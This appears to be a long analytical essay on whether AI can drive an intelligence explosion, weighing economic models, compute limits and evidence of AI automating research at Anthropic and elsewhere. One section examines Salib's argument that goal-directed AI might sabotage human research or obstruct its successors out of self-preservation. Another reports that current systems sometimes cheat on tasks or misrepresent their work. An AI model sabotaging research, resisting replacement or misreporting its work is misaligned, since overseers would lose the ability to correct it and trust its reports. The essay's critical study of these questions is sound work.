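Most of these calculations add up research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His model splits AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI can do with a given amount of computing power on the tasks it can already do. An AI that writes better code with the same computing power therefore counts as more efficient, which differs from everyday usage.

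Efficiency alone cannot sustain an explosion, because the tasks left to people limit total research effort, like the slow tenth of the procedure in Thorstad's example. If AI did nine-tenths of the tasks in unlimited quantities, and extra work on one task could never make up for a shortage of another, research effort would again rise at most tenfold. With Tadepalli's baseline degree of substitution between tasks, it would rise at most about 370-fold. That limit rises only if AI learns to do more of the remaining tasks.

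Improving capability alone fails for a different reason. If AI learned new tasks without needing less computing power, the laboratory would have to spread the same computers over more work. The number of automated researchers would stay fixed, and their progress would slow as ideas got harder to find.

An explosion thus requires a return above 1 for both efficiency and capability. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. He measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of its growth to software. From the human completion times of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the research that people still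 do. The resulting capability return is 3.45.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. In 49 per cent of them, both returns exceeded 1. In 37 per cent only the capability return did, in 7 per cent only the efficiency return did, and in the remaining 7 per cent neither did. He cautions that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the input ranges he chose.

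Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress also accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than the other five inputs combined. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fastest fifth.

The evidence for the capability estimate is weak. The 60 per cent figure comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours, while research projects can last for months. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which could be a serious omission. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tested whether researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power, but two versions of the analysis gave opposite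 answers. In Tadepalli's model, some tasks always remain for people, so it cannot describe what happens after full automation, which is where Chan and colleagues begin.

### Narrow accelerations and growth spurts

Some of the narrow work that drives the loop suits AI unusually well because a program can check the results quickly. An agent (a model that takes actions on a computer) can change the training code, run it, and see whether training got faster. In biology, it might have to wait for an experiment on living cells. This is why Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. Software, mathematics and games could advance very rapidly while messier work changed little.

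An acceleration that begins in a narrow area could spread. For example, a system trying to improve its benchmark scores could discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything. Whether that happens depends on what remains to be discovered, and growth models cannot predict it.

Acceleration can also be real but brief. Suppose training requires two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power that process needs to zero, training as a whole becomes only twice as efficient. The same happens when an algorithm is close to its limit. A program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call this brief acceleration a growth spurt, and while it lasts it could look just like the beginning of an explosion.

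In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results are consistent with them finding the easy improvements and then getting stuck, but they come from a single run on one problem, so they are weak evidence about AI research in general.

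### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, made a broader version of this argument in March 2026. He accepts that AI is automating engineering and will automate basic model research, and he thought 2026 would feel like a huge step. But he expects what he calls lossy self-improvement, in which friction builds up at every stage, so progress looks more linear than exponential in retrospect.

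Lambert's main objection is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error in predicting text. The best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging the model's other abilities, and he thinks this skill is much harder to automate. During his doctorate he saw great excitement about AutoML, techniques for finding neural network designs automatically, but it never changed his job.

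In Tadepalli's model, this would mean that the human share of research shrinks too slowly. His capability return of 3.45 doesn't really answer the objection, because METR's tasks have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, and Lambert already expects AI to do well on that kind of work. Tadepalli and Lambert disagree about where the bottleneck is, and the data come mostly from the part of research that both think AI can do.

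Lambert also doubts that laboratories can make good use of thousands of agents at once. Some researchers can direct 30 or 40 agents a day, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, which would lower λ. If λ fell to 0.6 and β stayed at 1.01, the value Chan and colleagues use, r would be about 0.6 and a fully automated loop would slow down.

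Historical estimates of r already include some of this loss, since human researchers duplicate each other's work too. The estimates would be too high only if AI systems duplicated more of each other's work than humans do. That seems likely for identical copies, and less likely if laboratories can train models that approach problems differently.

The last source of friction is that people will still decide who gets computing power and for which projects. Lambert himself expects this to slow improvement only very slightly, though he thinks it makes a laboratory unlikely to hand billions of dollars of computing power to AI without supervision.

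An explosion is still possible with losses, which every model in this section includes. The loop accelerates if enough of each gain survives to produce a larger one, and Lambert gives no figure for how much survives. "Linear" is also ambiguous. If he means a straight line on the ECI, which corresponds to exponential growth in efficiency, he is predicting r close to 1. If he means that efficiency itself will grow linearly after full automation, r would have to be 0.5 or less for any λ up to 1, which is below every central estimate in the table.

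An experiment could narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental computing power, then compare their progress. Using AI agents for the extra labour would make the test cheaper and let a laboratory measure directly how much it gains by going from 40 agents to 400.

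## Computing power, data and money

A software intelligence explosion would have to run on the chips a laboratory already has, and those chips must train new models, test ideas and run the AI systems that do the research. A better method may let the laboratory run twice as many automated researchers, but they would still share the same machines for their experiments. If the extra researchers spend most of their time waiting to run experiments, the cycle of AI improving AI stalls.

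### Researchers and experiments

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers and computing power start out equally important in a laboratory, which then gets a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips. Its total research effort rises 30-fold if σ = 2 and tenfold if σ = 1. If σ = 0.5, it almost doubles, and even an unlimited number of researchers could not raise it beyond double.

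In Whitfill and Wu's analysis, a fully automated loop with σ above 1 accelerates if r is above 1, as in the Jones model. With σ at exactly 1, extra researchers count for less, and r must exceed 2 if half of research spending goes on computing power. With σ below 1, lasting acceleration requires ideas to get easier to find as the technology improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI. Even without lasting acceleration, research effort could rise up to 16-fold at σ = 0.8 before the shortage of chips stopped it.

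To estimate σ, they collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, Google's DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how much more computing power per employee the laboratories used when its price fell relative to wages.

Their baseline version measures computing power directly. The price of computing power fell sharply relative to wages, and for each 1 per cent fall in that ratio, computing power per employee rose by about 2.6 per cent. That gives a σ of 2.58, well inside the range where a software explosion is possible.

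The alternative version counts experiments. If researchers must test ideas on models close to the size of the latest one, each experiment costs more as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore divide research compute by the compute used for frontier training. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the laboratories did not replace experiments with people. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Measuring the same purchases in hours of chip time instead suggests that laboratories can substitute flexibly between researchers and compute.

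Neither estimate is strong. Adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changes the answer, which should not happen if the baseline version is right. Pricing computing power differently also lowers the baseline estimate to 0.89, which moves it below the dividing line.

The experiments version has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. The estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments implies a ratio of nine to one, 27 times as high. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but when estimates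 for a single year are this far apart, nobody can be confident about how it changed over a decade.

How much computing power limits AI research depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size of a frontier training run, the same chips support a thousand times as many useful experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed gain like this doesn't change the condition for an explosion. AI systems that kept getting better at extrapolating from small runs to large ones could change it, because the number of useful experiments would then grow without new chips.

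### Methods that pay off only at scale

A shortage of chips can also reduce the benefit of a good idea. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that training efficiency for language models had risen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced this gain. They trained small models with and without well-known improvements and compared how much compute each version needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding published estimates for the ones they could not test still gave less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

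Most of the missing gain appears only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, the network design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy at predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the size of training runs in 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold. At the size of runs in 2023, switching from LSTMs to early transformers would account for a 352-fold gain.

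When a new design's advantage grows with the size of the training run, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips gains from it only once. Suppose the design has no advantage in a run of size 1, and its advantage doubles each time the run gets ten times larger. A laboratory with enough chips for a run of size 100 gets a single fourfold gain. A rival that makes its runs ten times larger every two years sees the advantage double every two years. The rival may record this as steady algorithmic progress, although nobody has had a new idea since the start and the progress would stop if it stopped adding chips.

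Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction accounts for a 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. Using that rate instead of the threefold a year in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration would lower r from 1 to about 0.7. If the supply of chips were frozen, r would presumably be lower still. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain comes from two changes that depend on scale, the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data.

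The history of that rule also shows how small experiments can mislead. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues derived a version that gave too little weight to data, partly because they had worked with small models. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022. Chan and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs. They can, but the first attempt contained an error that mattered only at large scale. A laboratory that can run only small tests might also discard an architecture as important as the transformer because it looks unimpressive in those tests.

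These results rest on a long extrapolation. The models tested had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the 2023 figures come from extending the measured trend to vastly larger runs. The researchers note that the totals are sensitive to how well they tuned the LSTM. The analysis also leaves out newer methods that train models to reason at length, which may depend on scale more or less than the transformer does.

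Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual model, in which better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable, is wrong. They describe an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the amount of compute. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 makes the AI ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing. At that limit, even a highly capable automated workforce would have no useful work left until more chips arrived.

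They also reply that laboratories may have found methods that suit large runs because the laboratories expected to have ever more chips, and so had little reason to look for anything else. Researchers with a fixed supply, human or automated, would look for methods that make better use of small runs. There is some support for this. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a small model by current standards, has fallen 700-fold since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year, which Cunningham and colleagues attribute to better algorithms. It is unknown whether a laboratory could keep up that rate for long without larger runs to learn from.

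### Data and training time

Better methods are also of limited use without suitable data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's 2025 argument that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", where data progress ranges from removing bad web pages to writing exercises for later rounds of training. If he is right, inventing new network designs matters less than it seems, and an automated laboratory would have to keep producing better data. Filtering web text looks like a one-time gain, since a laboratory can remove the bad pages only once. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028.

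Ho and colleagues (2024) take nearly the opposite view, that most algorithmic progress has helped models learn more from the same data. The evidence Gundlach and colleagues collected also counts against the strongest form of Millidge's claim, at least for the first round of training. In one large comparison, the training efficiency of most historical web datasets differed by no more than a factor of three, although the creators of a newer dataset claim a tenfold gain. Both factors are small compared with a total gain in the thousands. The comparison doesn't cover the later rounds of training, on which developers now spend substantial sums.

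The main way to get around the shortage of training data is to have models generate their own. In mathematics, for example, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training reinforces the attempts that succeeded. Nobody has to write out a solution, so the method can still work after people have nothing useful left to demonstrate. Developers still need varied problems with reliable checks, and AI systems may be able to help design those too.

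This method reduces the need for data but requires more compute, because failed attempts also use chip time. It works best where checking results is quick and takes little compute, as in much of AI research. Data limits therefore seem more likely to make progress uneven than to stop the software loop.

Training time is harder to avoid. With a fixed stock of chips, a laboratory can shorten a run only by putting less compute into it. Cutting a three-month run to two weeks leaves about 15 per cent of the compute. If the run uses the new design from the invented example, the design's advantage also falls, from 4-fold to about 2.3-fold. Together, the two losses leave the short run with about an eleventh of the long run's effective compute. Other methods would have to become about eleven times as efficient for the laboratory to get the old result in two weeks, and it would need further gains to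 get a more capable model.

### Chips, factories and investment

In reality, the stock of chips keeps growing. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would grow more than fivefold during the 17 months in which, by Chan and colleagues' calculation, software would become 360 times as efficient. That growth is substantial, but it may be too little if experiments have to grow in step with efficiency.

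The compute used to train notable models has grown even faster, by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. If both rates continued, the share of the world's chips used by the largest training runs would grow by about a third each year and tenfold within eight years. The two rates cover different periods, and data on training runs since 2024 are scarce, but training compute cannot outgrow the supply of chips forever.

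AI could increase the supply of computing power by helping to design better chips. A better design lets the same factory produce more computing power, which makes training and experiments cheaper. The cycle is slow because the chips still have to be manufactured and installed in a data centre. Chan and colleagues say hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. If a new generation of chips took three years, including one for design, fully automating design would still leave a two-year cycle.

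Making more chips of an existing design requires factories, and the cycle again takes years. It requires no new invention, so a developer with enough money can start at once, but AI can do less to speed it up while people and ordinary machines do the building. Improving the machines that print the most advanced chips takes even longer. By Ord's estimates of generation times, the software loop could repeat dozens of times before the next generation of those machines arrived.

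A better model earns more revenue or attracts more investment, and its developer spends the money on computing power for the next model. This loop can take only as long as raising the money and renting existing chips. If the developer needs a new data centre, the loop takes as long as building the centre and connecting it to power.

Cunningham and colleagues' model implies a threshold for this loop too. If a 2.7-fold increase in training compute adds 6.5 points on the ECI, investment alone would sustain acceleration once each extra point raised the budget for computing power by about 15 per cent. They don't estimate the actual increase per point, but revenue growth allows a rough estimate. AI companies' revenue has grown around threefold a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 are 16 ECI points apart and came out more than a year apart. If revenue quadrupled between the two releases,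 it rose by about 9 per cent per point. Some of that growth must have come from customers adopting models that already existed, so the true effect of capability is probably smaller.

The strengths of the software and investment loops add up, so the two could cross the threshold together even if neither does alone. If the figures of 9 per cent for each loop were right, they would already be enough, but both are probably too high. Still, calibrating the software loop alone may understate how close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration.

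Spending on AI can also rise or fall independently of capability, because it depends on investors. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment, rather than revenue, pays for most of what the laboratories spend. Laboratories can therefore receive money before a model has earned anything, or lose funding while models are still improving. Chan and colleagues write that frontier AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

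Nothing can triple every year for long without a much larger economy to support it, since it would grow 59,000-fold in a decade. So far, AI has done little to enlarge the economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. If they are right, better AI does much less to fund the chips for further progress by enlarging the economy than by raising the revenue of a few AI companies.

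Power supply and politics may slow data-centre construction before money runs out. Cunningham and colleagues list power among the likely constraints on computing growth. They also cite a report by The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, developers had cancelled projects worth $85 billion.

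Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how slower growth in computing power would affect progress. They use OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030 and assume that the time horizon keeps growing in proportion to compute, as it has in the past. If compute grew at half its former exponential rate, a horizon that had doubled every 131 days would double every 262. The most demanding milestones would be delayed longest, because more of the growth needed to reach them falls in the slower years. However, automated research could break the historical proportion, so the forecast assumes that the software loop stays weak.

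### Whether an AI would build its successor

All these loops assume that AI systems do the research their developers give them. Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that capable systems with goals of their own would have reason not to. His reason is that a more capable system threatens its less capable creator in the same way whether the creator is a person or a machine. He is answering the usual argument for expecting self-improvement, which is that greater ability helps with almost any goal. When he writes that an AI would "fear" its successor, he is describing how it would act and makes no claim about feelings.

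In his main example, developers train an AI to make paper clips, and it earns its rewards by bending metal, so it learns to pursue bending rather than making clips. It then trains a successor on the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and learns to pursue casting. It makes more clips, but from the original AI's point of view it is a dangerous failure, because it will use up metal that the original could have bent. The original AI therefore can't pass on its goal by copying the reward, and it can't easily copy the goal itself, which is spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

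Researchers have seen simple versions of this problem. They trained one AI to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting all the keys, including the worthless ones.

According to Salib, whether an AI would hold back depends on when it acquires three abilities: seeing the danger, improving AI, and aligning a successor, which means giving it the intended goals. He thinks they will probably arrive in that order, because each seems to require most of what the previous one does and more. Most people can follow the argument that advanced AI is dangerous, only a few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". The systems would also have to hold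 back together, which he thinks they might find easier than people do, since there would be few of them at first and they might be able to inspect one another's code. They might even sabotage human research to prevent a more capable rival.

Solving alignment would remove the obstacle, because an AI could then give its successor its own goals, and the successor would pose no threat to it. Salib finds this possibility less alarming than it sounds, because if alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon too.

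A more serious difficulty is that the loop doesn't need an AI with its own goals. Salib concedes in a footnote that people could improve AI using narrow systems that have no awareness of their situation. Such systems seem able to do much of the work that drives the software loop, such as speeding up training code. Some improvements also leave a model's goals unchanged. A laboratory that makes an existing model cheaper to run gets more research from it without training a successor. Salib objects that copies of a model may compete if each one's goal refers only to its own output, but the laboratory decides how many copies to run.

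The behaviour of current AI systems has so far given little support to Salib's prediction. GPT-4 could explain his argument in 2024. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and that code helps to produce their successors. This shows that a model can explain the argument and still help to build its successors. It doesn't refute Salib, because his argument concerns systems that plan around lasting goals of their own.

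Refusing would also protect an AI only if nobody else built the successor. Salib notes that developers are likely to stop running obsolete models, and he counts this as a further reason for an AI to obstruct research. It could equally be a reason to take part, since an AI that helps train the next model might influence its goals. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system used in automated research could "poison" the development of its successors. If an AI took part for this reason, its concern about its successor would not slow the loop.

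## How much AI research AI already does

Models such as Claude already help build their successors, but that help could range from fixing typos to running the lab. The strength of the software loop depends on which parts of the research these models can do and how much that speeds up the research as a whole.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a leading laboratory into six categories and more than sixty tasks. It is modeled on O\*NET, a database that economists use to split American jobs into tasks. The tasks range from watching a training run for faults to deciding whether a new training recipe deserves a bigger test. Broadly, the work consists of choosing a problem, having ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. Anthropic has published detailed figures on most of these stages, but it collected them from its own staff using its own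 product, Claude, and has a commercial interest in Claude looking capable.

### From writing code to choosing problems

AI has taken over more of the coding than of any other stage of AI research. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company previewed Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also put the share at 90 per cent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code that never reach production.

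People still specify what the code should achieve and review it. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agree. A separate Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it is merged. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website. Even so, human review has become a bottleneck because Claude produces code faster than people can read it.

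Claude runs experiments best when somebody else has fixed the goal and the scoring. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These figures depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against treating them as real training speed-ups. A lab that has spent years tuning its main training code would have much less to gain.

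Real engineering problems rarely come with a score. When a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours, which Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. On the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff set, Claude's success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged which sessions succeeded.

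There is less evidence about AI coming up with research ideas. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which a team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. Results were scored from zero, if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, to 100 per cent, if it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent, and they devised every experiment themselves.

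But the agents worked for 800 hours in total, compared with perhaps 80 for two people in a normal week, and used about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, which is a serious weakness if the purpose of small experiments is to improve large models.

Outside the big laboratories, the company Sakana built a system called AI Scientist-v2 that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper. In 2025, reviewers accepted the paper at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, this was the first fully AI-generated paper to pass peer review at a workshop, but experiments have so far confirmed few AI discoveries.

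Anthropic's best evidence about judgement comes from 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude was about to take a detour. Various models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then compared each proposal with what the researcher did. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's proposal as better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

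Anthropic chose those moments because the researcher had gone wrong. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude is quite good at suggesting a better step when a researcher is making a mistake. But to let it choose the next step on its own, a laboratory would need to know whether the researcher was about to make a mistake or already had a strong step in mind.

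People also still need to check results because AI systems can't always be trusted to report their own work accurately. According to Chan and colleagues, current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. GPT-6, OpenAI's latest model, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

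Anthropic says that people are still better than AI at deciding which research problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. It doubts that AI's weakness in these judgments will slow progress much, because breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart and most progress in between is incremental. Researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

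Choosing which ideas to test may matter more than that argument implies. Anthropic also reports that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. Once testing an idea takes almost no labour, a bad choice mostly wastes computing power, which the laboratory cannot increase at will. Lambert's doubts about making many ideas work together apply to this same part of the job.

### Anthropic's automation index

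In September 2026, Anthropic tried to sum all this up in one number. It said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. The figure comes from a prototype index that uses Epoch AI's six-level scale:

| Level | What AI does in a task |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Gives occasional help, such as looking things up |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task while a person does most of it |
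| 3 | Does large parts under close direction, and a person puts them together |
| 4 ("leads") | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or 4 and none was at level 5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A level 5 system would have to spot a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use.

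Sources give slightly different but compatible figures for the starting point. Mint puts the share at level 4 below 1 per cent in February 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*, citing The Washington Post, puts it at effectively zero that month. Chan and colleagues, who include Anthropic's Jack Clark, put it at 1 per cent in March. By any of these figures, nearly all the growth took place within about six months.

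Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Assigning the levels also takes a lot of judgement, and Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. Levels 3 and 4 differ mainly in how closely a person has to direct the work. If much of the work was just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a quarter of the work up to that level.

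The index also doesn't measure speed. Suppose the 26 per cent represents about a quarter of the time research used to take, and Claude now does this part instantly but helps with nothing else. Research would then go about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work at level 3, or smaller, because people still spend time supervising work at level 4.

About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August, so the company evidently finds some use for large numbers of them, despite Lambert's doubts. The amount of overlap in their work is unknown.

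Other laboratories have published less that is comparable. OpenAI says that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, and that agents that run code help train, evaluate and secure future models. Google says that its staff use AI in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or coming up with research ideas, though how much they use it depends on the task. Neither statement, as Chan and colleagues quote it, includes a number.

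### Trials and surveys of the productivity gain

A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure how much AI speeds people up. METR (2026) ran one with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), although the developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

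That result is for early-2025 tools, but people still quote it as if it applied to current ones. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Those ten took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The newcomers took 4 per cent less time, with an interval that also included zero.

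METR considers these later figures unreliable and probably too low, because the people who gain most from AI had started to avoid the experiment. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made the problem worse. As the tools improve, it becomes harder to find people who will work without them, so this kind of trial may fail when its results are most needed.

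METR (2026) also used records of what people did with AI to estimate how much time it saved. For seven of its own technical staff in January 2026, it estimated that Claude Code had cut the time for the tasks they used it on by a factor of between 1.5 and 13. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain, because people choose to use AI where it saves the most time and start tasks with it that they would otherwise not have done.

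AI can speed up a task more than it increases the value of someone's work, so METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a survey. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week, but the display may add little to the project. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics, doctoral students and founders. It asked how long they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

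The median answer was threefold for speed and between 1.4-fold and twofold for value, depending on the question. On one of the value questions, respondents put their gain at 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026.

METR thinks even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

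Anthropic's fourfold figure, which Cunningham and colleagues used to estimate the strength of the loop, comes from a similar but less detailed poll. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The question was about the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, so extra tasks should not have counted. METR suspects people answering Anthropic's surveys count such tasks regardless. Anthropic itself expects the true gain was somewhat lower than fourfold.

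Staff surveys can also mislead in the other direction. In February 2026, Anthropic argued, based partly on a survey of its staff, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its framing, small sample and coarse questions.

### Eight times the code

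Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure implies for research. He gives his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

He starts by assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest model,

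research output = (amount of code)^0.5 × (amount of other work)^0.5

Eight times as much code then gives about 2.8 (√8) times the research output, because the other half of the job, which includes thinking, planning and talking to colleagues, limits what extra code can achieve.

Kwa found that this depends surprisingly little on σ, which here measures how easily code can replace other work. If other work is hard to replace, researchers use the time saved on coding to do more of it, and producing eight times as much code in the little coding time left implies a very large speed-up per hour. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding and need a much smaller speed-up per hour to produce the same amount of code.

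| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
| 3 | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.07-fold |

The estimate is more sensitive to the value of the code. AI probably speeds up routine code more than the difficult code on which an experiment depends. Allowing for this lowers the gain to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers who did some tasks with AI allowed and others without it wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when AI was allowed. If Anthropic now uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same work, the middle of that range, the gain falls to about 2.

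Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues built a tool that draws the dependencies between all the tasks in a project, and redid a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Nobody would have written this code by hand. People may also write more code than they need because working with AI is fun. Kwa still thinks a gain below 2 is unlikely, and his central estimate is 2.5. If AI also helps with the other half of the job, the gain would be higher.

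Because research also needs computing power, a 2.5-fold gain per researcher speeds it up by less than that. To estimate how much less, Kwa uses a rough formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of research = (gain in labour)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

With the same computing power, a 2.5-fold gain in labour makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and a 3.5-fold gain would double its speed.

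This fits Anthropic's assessment fairly well. In April 2026, the company said that AI's effect on its overall pace was well short of a sustained doubling. In August, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster but still did not believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The fourfold gain in the staff poll is harder to reconcile with this, because it works out to a 2.1-fold speed-up under the formula. Either the staff overestimated their gain or computing power limits research more than it does in the formula.

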